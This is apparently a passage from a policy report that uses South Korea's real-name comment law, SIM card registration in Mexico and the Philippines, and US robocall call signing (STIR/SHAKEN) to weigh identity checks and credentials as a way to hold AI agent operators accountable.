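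Later evidence on the effect of an audience comes from Naver, a large Korean portal, which began to show each commenter's past comments in 2020. Bu reports in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* that the number of malicious comments Naver deleted fell by 63.3% between the start of the year and June, while total comments fell by only 0.7%. Naver had introduced user blocking and a better filter in the same months, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the comment histories. In *Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments*, Lee and Bang (2021) compared Naver with its rival Daum and found that comments became longer and more careful but no better in quality. These findings are compatible with Nagin's view that people fear the disapproval of others more than the courts.

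### Foreign sites and stolen records

In 2009 the regulator wanted YouTube to verify its Korean users. Google, which owns YouTube, refused and switched off uploads and comments for users in South Korea. According to Global Voices, users could get both back just by changing their country setting. The regulator considered punishing Google but then exempted it. Korean companies complained that they were paying for checks that their foreign competitors could skip.

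Lee writes that popular online pundits and critics of the government also took refuge in Google's services and Twitter. Criminologists call it displacement when offending moves elsewhere instead of stopping, but much of what moved in this case was lawful political comment. Nobody seems to have counted how many people left.

Meanwhile the identity records attracted thieves. In 2011 hackers took the personal information of more than 35 million people, over half the population, from Cyworld, a social network run by SK Communications. The real-name law obliged more sites to hold such records, and to hold them indefinitely if nobody deleted the post. It also made the stolen data useful, because anyone can pass a check that relies on a name and a number by entering somebody else's. Korea IT Times, quoted by Global Voices, blamed the policy for making Korean sites prime targets. That explanation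 is too simple for Cyworld, because the regulator exempted social networks and big sites had collected identity data before 2007.

### The ruling of August 2012

Three people who had tried to comment anonymously, and the news site Media Today, challenged the law in the Constitutional Court. On 23 August 2012 all eight judges found it unconstitutional.

The Constitutional Court of Korea accepted that people who know they can be identified and punished should write more carefully, and that this was a legitimate aim, but it doubted that the law achieved it. The regulator's own research did not show that defamatory or insulting posts had fallen significantly. Investigators could already trace many authors through their internet addresses. Using another person's computer might defeat that method, but an offender could defeat the identity check just as easily by using another person's name and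 registration number. The judges also thought that a rule so different from those of other countries would end up as "an empty slogan", because users could move to foreign sites.

The court also held that enforcing existing laws properly would deter people more than verifying everyone's identity. It cited no study for this, and Nagin's reviews found only limited evidence that tracking down culprits deters crime.

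The judges reasoned that most users do not know exactly which comments are illegal. Someone who has to give a name and number before criticising a politician may therefore decide it is safer to say nothing, even if the criticism would be lawful. The judges wrote that the law treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers", and that abuse by a few did not justify restricting the great majority. Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all on sites that required one.

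### Attempts to bring it back

The ruling applied to private websites and left identity checks on public bodies' message boards in place. The Constitutional Court of Korea upheld those checks in 2022 by five votes to four, as Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution*. In January 2021, the court had struck down a separate rule for news sites during election campaigns.

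The public continued to favour real names. In October 2019, after another celebrity's death, a poll that Son and Jeong cite found 69.5% in favour of a real-name system for comments and 24.0% against. Supporters proposed a weaker "semi-real-name" system that would display each commenter's full user ID and internet address. Asia Economy's *Can We Reduce 'Akple'?* covers the debate over such a bill in 2021. An industry representative told ETNews that a system which didn't display actual names would change little at the major services. The newest amendment to the same Act, in force since July 2026, concerns false and manipulated information. *Two Months Since the False and Manipulated Information Act Took Effect* (Lee, 2026) reports that the industry's self-regulatory body found that the amendment applied to none of the first 27 cases it reviewed.

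### A small threat to abusers and a cost for everyone

A rough comparison shows that most people who posted abuse could expect nothing to happen to them, whether or not the site knew their name. In the two months after the law took effect, the one portal forum that Cho and Kim studied still carried more than 5,000 posts a month with slanderous expressions. In 2009, the whole country had 4,752 cases of online defamation and insult, or about 400 a month, according to police figures in Asia Economy's *"XX, Live Straight" Can 'Malicious Comments' Really Disappear?*. The conclusion holds even though many of the slanderous posts were not crimes, since Cho and Kim's list of expressions includes a vulgar nickname for the president. Cases rose to 16,633 in 2019, long after the law ended, so people could evidently bring complaints without it.

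In Becker's terms, verification had raised the chance of tracing an author who used his own identity, but p, the probability of a sanction, stayed low because few cases went beyond tracing. Verification also imposed a small burden, c, in effort and privacy on everyone who wanted to comment. A person comments only if the benefit b is greater than c + p × S, where p now includes the chance of punishment for something the writer believed was legal. Someone with a mild opinion about a news story has a very small b and is among the first to stop commenting, while someone who is furious, or paid to post, continues.

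Cho and Kim's counts suggest that some harmless comments disappeared, at least for a while. The forum lost about 1,950 posts a month in the first 60 days. Posts with swear words fell by about 300 and posts with slanderous expressions by about 800. Even if no post contained both, about 850 of the lost posts had neither.

Identity checks for AI agents would also burden every customer, including hobbyists and the whistleblowers whom Chan and colleagues worry about. Someone who wants to try an agent for an afternoon may not think it worth sending a company a passport scan, particularly after reading about a theft like Cyworld's. But a fraudster who expects to make thousands from the account will send one, and may well use somebody else's passport.

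## Mandatory SIM card registration and the trade in registered identities

Most governments require phone companies to know who owns each line, so the companies have dealt with borrowed identities for two decades. A SIM card is the chip that connects a phone to a mobile network. Customers on monthly contracts give their names for billing, but without mandatory registration, anyone can buy a prepaid card with cash without giving a name. If the buyer makes a threatening call, police have the number but no record of who bought the card. Under mandatory registration, the company must record the buyer's identity before activating the card and give that record to the authorities on request. According to Privacy International's *Timeline of SIM Card Registration Laws*, this lets the state identify a card's owner and infer who is "most likely" using it.

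Brazil, Germany and Switzerland introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2003, and by early 2021 Privacy International counted 157 governments that required proof of identity. Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?* gives a newer count of over 160, of which just over 35 also require biometrics such as fingerprints or a face scan. In Europe, 19 of the 28 countries in Cullen International's *19 EU countries mandate the registration of prepaid customers* (2025) have a mandate. The United States and the United Kingdom do not, and Denmark did not in 2021.

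### Mexico's three registries

Mexico set up its first registry in 2009 to help fight kidnapping and extortion. Observatorio Nacional Ciudadano, a Mexican group that monitors crime, says the registry reached only about 20 million lines, and that by 2010 the database was reportedly on sale online for 500 pesos.

Legislators repealed the law three years after introducing it. GSMA's *The Mandatory Registration of Prepaid SIM Card Users* (2013), a paper by the mobile operators' trade association, lists the Senate's reasons. Between 2009 and 2010, recorded extortion calls per day had risen by 40% and kidnappings by 8%. The senators also concluded that the policy wrongly assumed that criminals would use cards registered to themselves or their accomplices. The companies' thousands of distributors could not always check what customers told them. The law had probably also encouraged criminals to steal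 phones, register cards fraudulently and bring in unregistered cards from abroad.

A second law, in April 2021, required biometric data from anyone buying a new SIM card. A year later, Mexico's Supreme Court struck down the entire decree (SCJN, 2022).

The third registry opened on 9 January 2026 and ties each line to a name and a CURP, the personal identity number of Mexican residents. Vanguardia's *Sheinbaum defiende el registro de líneas de teléfono celular* (2026) reports that President Claudia Sheinbaum defends it as a measure against extortion. By early June, people had registered 56.7 million of the country's 154 million lines. The government extended the deadline from June to December, and Periódico Correo's *México vincula 107 millones de líneas móviles al registro obligatorio de celulares* (2026) reports a total of 107.8 million on 5 December. Some of these users did not choose to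 register. Gutiérrez's *Hola, tu línea ya está vinculada a tu CURP* (2026) reports that customers complained in June that operators had linked their lines without asking, which the regulator had allowed for monthly contracts.

The market in registered lines developed alongside the registry. Villa y Caña (2026), in *Imparable, mercado negro de chips; ven fracaso en el registro de celulares*, found dozens of social media adverts for cards that supposedly needed no further registration, priced at 50 to 400 pesos (about $3 to just over $20). The regulator replied that these were either scams or lines that had been active before January and would stop working if nobody registered them. It also argued that the trade proves anonymity was the criminals' main tool, according to Cuarto Poder's *Mercado negro de chips registrados es investigado*.

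Some of the adverts probably were scams, but other sellers did have registered cards. El Imparcial's *Periodista descubre que su CURP está vinculada ilegalmente a un chip* (2026) describes how a journalist discovered that a card on the black market was linked to his own CURP. In August, staff at a phone company's shop offered a customer two cards that already had a name attached, according to El Punto Crítico's *Persiste venta informal de SIMs sin registro oficial* (2026). The regulator is right that people only pay for anonymity if they value it, but a working trade also means that they can still get it.

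*Con eSIM extranjeras, mexicanos le dan la vuelta al registro telefónico obligatorio* (Ávila, 2026) describes Mexicans who avoid the registry by using foreign eSIMs, which are SIMs downloaded as software. They said they feared that someone would steal their data. That fear is reasonable after the 2010 leak, so not everyone who evades a registry is a criminal.

### The Philippines

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed the Philippine SIM Registration Act in October 2022. He said it would give police the tools to solve crimes and provide "a strong deterrence against the commission of wrongdoing".

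Traders were selling registered cards before the first deadline had passed. In April 2023 the authorities made the first arrests under the Act, of a Chinese businessman and a Filipino who were allegedly selling cards for 1,500 to 2,500 Philippine pesos each (about $27 to $45). The authorities seized 100 cards registered under fictitious names, as the economist JC Punongbayan recounts in Rappler. The cards were reportedly linked to a mobile wallet app, so a fraudster could use them to collect money as well as make calls, which may explain why they cost more than the Mexican ones. That September, the National Bureau of Investigation told a Senate hearing that even absurdly fake identity documents could get through registration, according to Daily Tribune's *Why scams run rings around SIM registration*.

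Manila Bulletin's *SIM card registration works* reports that Philippine police recorded 42.9% less cybercrime after the country's SIM registration law took full effect. The Daily Tribune counters that fraud persists even under strict rules and often moves to encrypted messaging apps or overseas call centres. But a scam on a messaging app still counts as cybercrime if the victim reports it, so a change of platform alone wouldn't produce such a fall. The law may have helped, but fewer victims may have gone to the police, or other police work may have had an effect. Comparing one country's records before and after the law cannot separate these explanations.

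### How a straw registrant works

The easiest way to evade a registry is to have someone else register. A straw registrant signs up for a phone line and hands it over, so police who trace a call made on it reach the registrant instead of the caller.

Call the payment to the registrant f, the chance that he gets into trouble q, and the cost of that trouble to him L. He gains from the sale if

f > q × L

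If a seller thinks there is a 1 in 500 chance of trouble that would cost him $1,000, he will sell a line registered in his name for anything over $2. A fraudster who expects to make thousands from the line could pay him hundreds, but doesn't need to, because almost any adult with an identity card can supply the same thing. Competition between sellers keeps the price near the least that a poor or careless person will accept. That would explain why a registered line in Mexico can cost so little even though anonymity is worth far more to a professional criminal.

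Many registrants don't know that their identities are being used. In June 2022 Malaysian police arrested seven people who had allegedly activated prepaid cards with personal data supplied by other syndicates. The people whose data was used were not paid and could not refuse, but an investigator tracing the cards would come to them first. Mexico's senators cited this danger as a reason to repeal registration, warning that victims of identity theft could be falsely accused. GSMA's 2013 paper mentions reports that some Australian criminals bought phone shops to supply themselves with untraceable cards.

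A government can try to make straw registrants more expensive by prosecuting them more often. If that raises q from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, the seller in the example will want more than $50. That is still a small expense for a fraudster, and the punishment falls on the seller, who earned least from the crime.

Stricter checks work better against stolen identities than against willing sellers. Pakistan compares customers' fingerprints with a national identity register, and GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) describes verification against such a register as the design least prone to identity fraud. Fingerprint checks make it much harder to register a card with a stranger's identity number, but they don't stop people from registering cards in their own names and selling them. A Philstar article (2022) that discusses Pakistan's problems with registration reports a nonprofit's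 warning that criminals may still get around the rules and create black markets.

Police can't assume that anyone using another person's SIM card is hiding something. The head of a household often activates cards for the whole family, according to GSMA's 2016 paper. In interviews for *User Experiences with Third-Party SIM Cards and ID Registration* (2023), people in Kenya and Tanzania overwhelmingly supported registration, including those who used a card in someone else's name. But six of them thought the rules could force people to use such cards, putting both the user and the legal owner at greater risk. One had lost an identity card and could not register with a photocopy.

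When many people innocently use SIM cards registered to someone else, a law against it lets the authorities choose whom to charge. In 2020 Tanzanian prosecutors charged the comedian Idris Sultan with failing to register a card that had previously belonged to another person, soon after he posted a video of himself laughing at an old photograph of the president.

Some fraudsters don't need a SIM card. Many online platforms text a code to check that a new account belongs to someone with a phone, and sellers will receive that code for a buyer. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced an index that tracks the daily price of this service for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The price is typically under 30 US cents, according to The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). If a platform accepts foreign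 numbers, the buyer can choose one from a country with loose rules, and a strict registry at home makes no difference. Accounts with AI providers can be traded in much the same way as phone lines.

### Is there evidence that registration reduces crime?

GSMA, the mobile industry's association, writes in *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs*, a policy page last updated in October 2025, that there is "no empirical evidence" that registration directly reduces crime, and that governments should not mandate it. It made the same claim about the evidence in its 2013 and 2016 papers.

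GSMA has an interest in the matter because the operators it represents, nearly 800 in 2016, pay for the checks and lose customers who fail to register. Telenor, a Norwegian phone company, lost 6.3 million subscriptions in Myanmar in 2020 when it deactivated cards to comply with new rules. But people outside the industry have reached a similar view. In the law review article *Missed Connections?*, Krishnakumar writes that governments have offered no empirical evidence of a benefit and that the existing evidence is largely anecdotal. The article also finds no public evidence that unregistered phones do more harm than registered ones, so both the policy's benefits and the assumption behind it are untested.

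Some opponents treat this lack of evidence as proof that registration fails. Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration* cites Mexico's repeal and says the evidence is "clear" that registration has no direct effect on crime. Privacy International writes that the European Commission looked at member states' evidence in 2012 and concluded that there was no benefit. But GSMA quotes the commissioner making a narrower claim, that there was "at present" no evidence of a need for a common European approach.

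The Mexican crime figures are weak evidence against registration. They have the same flaw as the Philippine police figure, which points the other way. Extortion might have risen even faster without the registry, or more victims might have reported it, and a registry with 20 million lines was a poor test of the idea. The senators' argument that criminals do not register in their own names is more persuasive than their statistics.

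Neither GSMA nor Krishnakumar cites a study that isolates the effect of SIM registration on crime. Such a study would be difficult, since a registration law usually covers a whole country and a government may pass it because crime is already rising.

Mexico may have created a partial opportunity to test whether registration reduces extortion in August 2026, when it began suspending unregistered lines in stages, starting with numbers ending in 0. The last digit of a phone number is unrelated to its owner's honesty, so researchers could check whether reports of extortion from those numbers fell compared with the rest. They would still have to find out how many extortionists switched to a number ending in another digit.

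### Solving crimes without preventing them

Supporters can answer that a registry is worth having even if it deters nobody. Noticias NPI reports that Sheinbaum's 2025 proposal would give security agencies access to phone users' records to gather evidence about extortion and kidnapping. The records can serve this purpose as long as some offenders are careless, but deterrence requires people to expect to get caught and change their behaviour in advance. A registry could therefore help police solve more crimes without reducing the number committed.

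There is some reason to think that investigators need the help of registration records. In the Swiss debate of 2003, a member of parliament said that prepaid phones featured in 60–70% of police interceptions and in 90–100% of organised crime cases. A record can be useful even when the name on it isn't the user's. Someone who agreed to register a card for another person may know who bought it, and finding several lines in one name may help police connect frauds that looked separate. But if a syndicate registered the card with stolen data, the person on record knows nothing, and police have spent time investigating a victim.

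After the London bombings of July 2005, a British expert group of police, intelligence agencies and phone companies concluded that compulsory registration "would not deliver any significant new benefits to the investigatory process". The group also thought it would weaken the existing voluntary schemes, presumably by adding false records to those of people who had registered by choice and had little reason to lie. Outsiders cannot check the group's reasoning because its report is confidential, but one would normally expect police and intelligence agencies to favour more data. Mexico's assessment likewise found that the first registry had not helped to investigate or prosecute the crimes it was meant to address.

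## Signed phone calls in the United States: a working credential system under abuse

The United States has no SIM registration law, but since 2021 it has required phone companies to sign calls. The main target was illegal robocalls, in which an automatic dialler rings people and plays a recorded or artificial voice. Robocallers resemble the operators of AI agents because one person can anonymously reach huge numbers of people. Many robocallers also display a false number, which is called spoofing.

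Call signatures work much like the credentials some governments want AI agents to present, so their five years of use are the closest available test of that idea. The signatures have made illegal calls easier to trace. But phone companies also sign calls for robocallers who pay them, and the government collects little of what it fines the callers.

### How a phone company signs a call

The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the initials of two technical standards. Congress required it in the TRACED Act of December 2019, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, gave the large ones until June 2021 to adopt it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026), smaller companies had until 2022 or 2023, and nearly all have had to sign calls on their internet-based networks since the end of 2023.

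The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules, describes how signing works:

1. The caller's phone company creates a small digital record containing the caller's number, the company's own name and a level (A, B or C) for how well it knows the caller. It signs the record and sends it along with the call, together with the location of the public key that others need to check the signature.
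2. Any companies in the middle of the route pass the record on.
3. The recipient's phone company uses the key to check that the signature is genuine. It can then use the level and the signer's name to decide whether to connect the call, label it as likely spam or block it.

Level A means that the signing company put the call onto the network, has identified its customer and has verified that the customer may use the number. Level B means that it has identified the customer but has not verified the customer's right to use the number. Level C covers calls from people with whom the company has no relationship, such as calls arriving from abroad, and any other call that doesn't qualify for A or B.

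The signature identifies a phone company, so anyone who wants the caller's name has to ask that company, much as the victim of an AI agent would have to ask the provider. The company that chooses the call's attestation level also earns money from the caller.

### Who issues and revokes certificates

A company needs a certificate to sign calls. The Governance Authority, which the phone industry runs, sets the rules. A firm called iconectiv applies them and gives each approved company a token. The company shows this token to one of 11 certification authorities to get its certificate. Certificates expire, so a company that loses its token will eventually be unable to sign calls.

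To get a token, a company must file a revenue form with the FCC, hold an industry company code and appear in the Robocall Mitigation Database, where phone companies describe how they prevent illegal calls. The FCC complains that these conditions don't include checking whether the applicant is a legitimate business. The smallest companies pay a $450 fee.

More than 1,900 companies were taking part at the end of 2025, including over 550 that joined that year, according to the Governance Authority's annual report, STI-GA (2026). That year the system's administrators revoked the tokens of 99 companies for unpaid fees and 99 for missing revenue data. Seven more faced revocation after the FCC deleted their database filings.

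The FCC writes that the Governance Authority has never permanently revoked a token on its own initiative except for unpaid fees or missing data. The Authority says the companies it confronted over improper signing fixed the problem, some after temporarily losing their tokens. Still, a company could vouch for robocallers for years and be at greater risk of permanently losing its token over an unpaid fee.

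### Following a call to its source

A traceback starts with a suspicious call, which might be reported by a victim's bank, the police or an app that collects voicemails. The Industry Traceback Group, a consortium of phone companies, asks the recipient's phone company which company passed it the call, then asks that company the same question, and so on until it reaches the caller's phone company or a dead end. According to the FCC's *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025), investigators once needed a separate subpoena for every company on the route. Since January 2024, companies have had to answer the Group within 24 hours.

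A signature can shorten the search by identifying the caller's phone company immediately. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025*, a summary of the Group's findings, reports that the originating company had signed the call in 65% of tracebacks. But in about 1,000 tracebacks, a company further along the route had signed at level A or B, which are only for the company where the call starts. A few companies kept signing with revoked certificates.

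The Group began 3,606 tracebacks of suspected illegal robocalls in 2024. In 69% of those it completed, the caller's phone company warned them or cut them off, down from 84% in 2023. Losing an account is a small setback for a robocaller if another phone company will accept them.

### Fewer complaints about false numbers, but billions of calls

Americans received 4.2 billion robocalls in April 2026, or about 13 each, according to the Congressional Research Service. The count comes from YouMail, a company that sells call blocking, and includes legal calls such as appointment reminders. The Service credits STIR/SHAKEN with reducing illegal and spoofed robocalls by about 11% from 2021 to 2022. It also says the effect on total robocall volume is hard to pinpoint, because volume often drops after a new countermeasure and recovers once robocallers find a way around it.

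The official figures are complaints to the FCC, which counts them by the type of rule the caller allegedly broke.

| Year | False caller ID | Recorded voices, autodialling and junk faxes | Sales calls to numbers on the Do Not Call list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 53,763 | 38,657 | 92,043 |
| 2021 | 57,075 | 46,189 | 97,677 |
| 2022 | 39,744 | 39,436 | 70,753 |
| 2023 | 31,594 | 31,042 | 57,917 |
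| 2024 | 29,180 | 33,137 | 73,028 |

From 2021 to 2024, complaints about spoofed caller ID fell by 49%, while the other two types fell by 28% and 25%. In 2024, spoofing complaints were still falling while the others rose. This pattern roughly fits the idea that signing made spoofing less useful and many robocallers kept calling but used real numbers. The evidence is weak, because one complaint can count as more than one type, people often can't tell whether a number is false, and the FCC introduced faster tracebacks and more call blocking in the same years.

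Tom Walker, who spent 20 years leading fraud investigations for AT&T and T-Mobile, found more direct signs that robocallers use real numbers. His analysis of 1.77 million complaints from October 2024 to July 2025 appears in *Top US Expert Slams FCC for 'Intentionally' Hiding Robocall Crime Statistics*, an article on Commsrisk, a trade site that is fiercely critical of the FCC. He found that 74% of the complaints involved numbers belonging to 23 companies, which control about 19% of the assigned number ranges and mainly sell internet phone numbers to users and resellers. If robocallers mostly invented their numbers, complaints should be spread across phone companies in proportion to the numbers each one controls.

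Some of the activity may also have moved to text messages, which STIR/SHAKEN does not cover. Automated texts rose from an average of 7.3 billion a month in 2021 to 19.2 billion in December 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. Many of those texts are legal, and texting was growing anyway, so the increase does not show how much activity moved from calls to texts.

### How many calls arrive signed, and at what level

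The most regular figures on signatures come from TransNexus, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells software for signing calls and blocking robocalls. Its sample isn't random, since it counts the calls that hundreds of its customers receive from other phone companies. The FCC's 2026 proposals also rely largely on figures from companies and trade associations.

According to TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026), 44.5% of calls arrived signed. The table compares this with TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from June 2026* (2026) and the July and August 2026 issues. The last column covers the ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among the calls they sign.

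| Month in 2026 | Calls that arrived signed | Share of the ten companies' signed calls at level A |
|---|---|---|
| February | 44.5% | 83.7% |
| June | 48.8% | 97.4% |
| July | 54.3% | 98.6% |
| August | 54.8% | 71% |

In June, the ten companies with the worst records gave the top level to nearly every call they signed. Some of them may be small, because TransNexus ranks companies by percentage rather than number of calls. The list can also change from month to month, which may explain the drop in August.

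Across all companies, level A calls are still less likely to be robocalls. In June, 1.9% of level A calls were robocalls, compared with 6.4% at level B and 8.4% at level C. But level A is so common that, by TransNexus's figures, about 38% of signed robocalls had it. A phone company that trusted every level A call would let all of those through.

About half of calls arrive without a signature, mostly because part of the route runs on older equipment that cannot carry one. TNS (2025), another company that sells call analysis, found that 84% of calls between the largest phone companies were signed in the first half of 2025, but only 21% where smaller ones were involved. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspects that some companies deliberately route calls over old equipment to "launder their identity" from the calls they have signed.

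### Why companies vouch for robocallers

A call can have a valid signature whatever its purpose. If a fraudster rents a number and his phone company checks that he rented it, the company is correct to sign his calls at level A. This may be the usual case, as only about 75 of the 2025 tracebacks involved a false number signed at level A. The American Bankers Association looked specifically at 12,900 calls that spoofed the numbers of banks, retailers and healthcare companies. More than half were signed at level A or B, so someone had vouched for a number that the caller had no right to use.

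Phone companies have a financial reason not to scrutinise the calls they carry. Numeracle, a caller-identity firm, told the FCC that companies earn money from the volume of calls, not from their honesty. Wholesale calls to American mobiles cost less than a cent a minute, and many internet phone companies bill in six-second steps, so it is cheap to call thousands of people who hang up. The FCC describes a cottage industry of small companies that specialise in these calls, often with a handful of staff, rented servers and a virtual office.

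Suppose a phone company earns m a month from a robocaller, expects to last t months before somebody cuts it off, and then loses L. Signing his calls pays if

m × t > L

L is a business worth billions for a national carrier, but for a company that exists mainly on paper, it is the cost of setting up the next one. Hypothetically, if the robocaller brings in $5,000 a month and a new company costs $10,000, two months of that income cover the replacement.

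In practice the owners may have much longer. Walker identified 49 phone companies that had received more than five traceback requests between April 2023 and December 2024 and ignored at least 85% of them. The FCC took an average of two years to remove 31 of them from its database, and the other 18 were still in good standing when he wrote. At $5,000 a month, two years of operation would bring in $120,000.

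This is the straw registrant's calculation on a larger scale, and some of the companies are straw registrants themselves. The Industry Traceback Group found database filings made under the stolen identities of companies and people. Walker had warned the FCC that Chase Tech's contact person was a victim of identity theft. The company had filed a medical journal article about hysterectomies as its plan for preventing robocalls. The FCC removed Chase Tech ten months after Walker's warning.

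The Group came across 714 companies in 2024, 275 of them for the first time, and in 2025 it came across an average of at least 30 new ones a month. If the companies that vouch for AI agents also earn money from the operators, they will face the same temptation, and a certificate will be only as trustworthy as the least careful company that can issue one.

### Fines that nobody collects

In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Steve Kramer had paid someone $150 to make the recording. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them, and Kramer's phone company, Lingo Telecom, signed 3,978 of them at level A.

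Tracing worked, and in September the FCC fined Kramer $6 million. By December he had not paid, and the FCC passed the case to the Department of Justice. Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and to check its customers more thoroughly.

Kramer's was the only fine the FCC finalised against a robocaller in 2024, a year with 3,606 tracebacks. One fine can cover thousands of calls, and the states and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also bring cases, so the rate of punishment is higher than one in 3,606. But the FCC reports that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalties or criminal fines that year under the main robocall law. The FCC cannot sue for unpaid fines itself, and has referred ten to the Department of Justice since 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department was actively pursuing two of the first nine. The Department often cannot find the people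 fined or has more urgent cases.

The Service also writes that the Department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man in 2024, which contradicts the FCC's figure of zero. The most likely explanation is that a court ordered him to pay and he had not done so. In another case that year, a company that had helped place billions of illegal calls accepted a $10 million penalty but paid none of it because it had no money.

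The FTC has done better. The law firm Orrick (2026) reports that enforcement of the national Do Not Call registry, created in 2003, has brought in nearly $400 million from violators. Some of the violators were presumably ordinary businesses, which are much easier to fine than fraudsters because they have bank accounts and reputations to protect.

### The case for pressure on the companies in the middle

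If illegal callers are hard to find and even harder to fine, the alternative is to pursue the phone companies that carry their calls, which are far fewer. The United States has about 471 million phone lines, but the FCC's database listed only 10,872 phone companies in April 2026. A small number of these companies carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX, a conferencing company that campaigns against robocalls, attributed 80% of the illegal calls it analysed to 25 carriers and 90% of the problematic ones to 45.

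A regulator can also punish a phone company without collecting any money, by removing it from the database. Other companies are not allowed to accept calls directly from a company that isn't listed, so removal cuts it off from the network. Bercu (2025), who runs the Industry Traceback Group, told Congress that this power "gives real teeth to the regime". Removal stops calls before they reach anyone, so it is closer to Nagin's police officer on patrol than to a detective.

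The FTC attributes the fall in robocall complaints since their 2017 peak to its cases against internet phone companies and suppliers of dialling software. The agency is judging its own work, but complaints peaked four years before STIR/SHAKEN took effect, so call signing can't explain the whole decline.

The FCC has only recently used removal on a large scale. In August 2025 it removed 185 companies that had appeared in tracebacks, and later that month it removed more than 1,200 others with faulty filings. It is too early to say whether this reduced illegal calls. According to Commsrisk, robocall complaints to the FTC doubled between December 2024 and September 2025, but most of that period came before the removals. Removing many of these companies may also have had little effect. The FCC had first threatened to remove more than 2,000, and when the Governance Authority checked that list for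 companies that could sign calls, it found only 52 candidates.

Removal also depends on other phone companies caring about what they carry. The National Consumer Law Center told the FCC about SK Teleco, a company that numerous tracebacks had identified as a source of scam calls. The companies that took its traffic knew about the tracebacks and kept connecting its calls.

### The FCC's 2026 proposals

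Phone companies already have a general duty to know their customers, but the rules don't specify how. In April 2026 the FCC asked for comments on what information the companies should collect from new and renewing customers, and how they should verify it and keep it up to date.

The proposals of May 2026 are more detailed and deal with "upstream" companies, the ones that hand over calls for another company to carry. Before accepting their traffic, a phone company would have to:

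- collect the upstream company's real address, bank details, owners' names and copies of its leaders' identity documents;
- speak to at least one of its owners or leaders, and look for signs of a sham, such as stock photos of staff or a strong resemblance to a company it has already cut off;
- check its record with the FCC, and monitor its calls once service begins;
- refuse or end service if the evidence reasonably suggests that it carries or is likely to carry illegal calls.

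Current rules require companies to take reasonable steps only against a "high volume" of illegal traffic from upstream, but the new duty would cover all illegal calls. The FCC also asks whether it should be able to hold companies liable if they "knew or should have known" what an upstream company was doing. Under that standard, ignoring a string of tracebacks would be riskier, because a company could no longer defend itself by saying it had never looked into them.

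The Governance Authority would have to vet applicants in a similar way, investigate misuse without waiting for a formal complaint, and permanently exclude companies that break the rules. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026), a third set of proposals issued in July, is meant to keep removed companies from coming back under another name.

In the inequality, vetting raises L, because a convincing company costs more to set up than a sham, and monitoring shortens t. A bill before Congress, H.R. 6152, would raise L more directly by requiring phone companies to post a bond before they start operating. The government could then collect from the bond instead of searching for an owner who has disappeared, and insurers would have a reason to look closely at the companies they cover.

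All this burdens honest companies. The FCC asks whether carriers might use the new duties as an excuse to shut out competitors, and how to protect the identity documents that carriers would collect. INCOMPAS (2026), a trade association for smaller carriers, objects that a related plan to limit the resale of phone numbers would disrupt legitimate wholesale business. It wants the FCC to concentrate on replacing the old equipment that loses signatures.

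Calls from abroad will be the hardest test of the approach. The Congressional Research Service cites research suggesting that a large share of illegal robocalls, and possibly most, start overseas. About half of tracebacks ended with a foreign source in 2020, and fewer than 10% did in 2025. This drop may overstate the progress, because the figure depends on where phone companies say they are based, and most of the new ones say they are in the United States. Some foreign callers may have given up, but others may have registered an American company.

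If a call openly comes from abroad, the FCC can act against the gateway, the American company that lets the call into the country, even when it can't act against the caller. Mondaq's *FCC Proposes $4.5 Million Fine Against Gateway Provider* describes a case against a gateway that carried scam calls from a foreign company not listed in the database. The FCC held that the steps the gateway took afterward did not excuse it for accepting the calls.

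## Closing attack-for-hire websites: displacement and the limits of borders

A robocaller who switches to text messages because signed calls have become risky has not been deterred. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement for decades, mostly in street crime, and have found less of it than sceptics expect. But switching methods is much easier online. Some of the best evidence on online displacement comes from websites that sell attacks on other people's internet connections. Police have been arresting the owners and closing the sites for about a decade, and researchers have counted the attacks before and after these actions.

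### Displacement on the street

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit, such as better security at cash machines. They looked for displacement and its opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls in places or categories that the measures didn't target. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down their results. The percentages are shares of individual checks, not of studies, because one evaluation could check for several kinds of shift in crime.

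| Where crime might move | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Another type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Another target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Another method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Another time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

In 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime usually moved to another place than was prevented. But displacement was more common than diffusion for every kind of movement except movement between places. That makes the overall totals less reassuring for online offenders, who are more likely to change their method or target than their physical location. Many of the studies also had designs too weak to show either effect with certainty, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*.

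Guerette and Bowers left out targeted policing, which Braga, Turchan and colleagues review in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019). They found 78 tests of concentrating police on the places with the most crime, 62 of which showed noteworthy reductions. In 46 of the tests, researchers also checked whether crime had moved, usually to the surrounding blocks. Taken together, the results suggested diffusion of the benefits. But foot patrols in Philadelphia displaced some violent crime, though less than they prevented, and in Bogotá property crime rose more nearby than it fell on the patrolled streets. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

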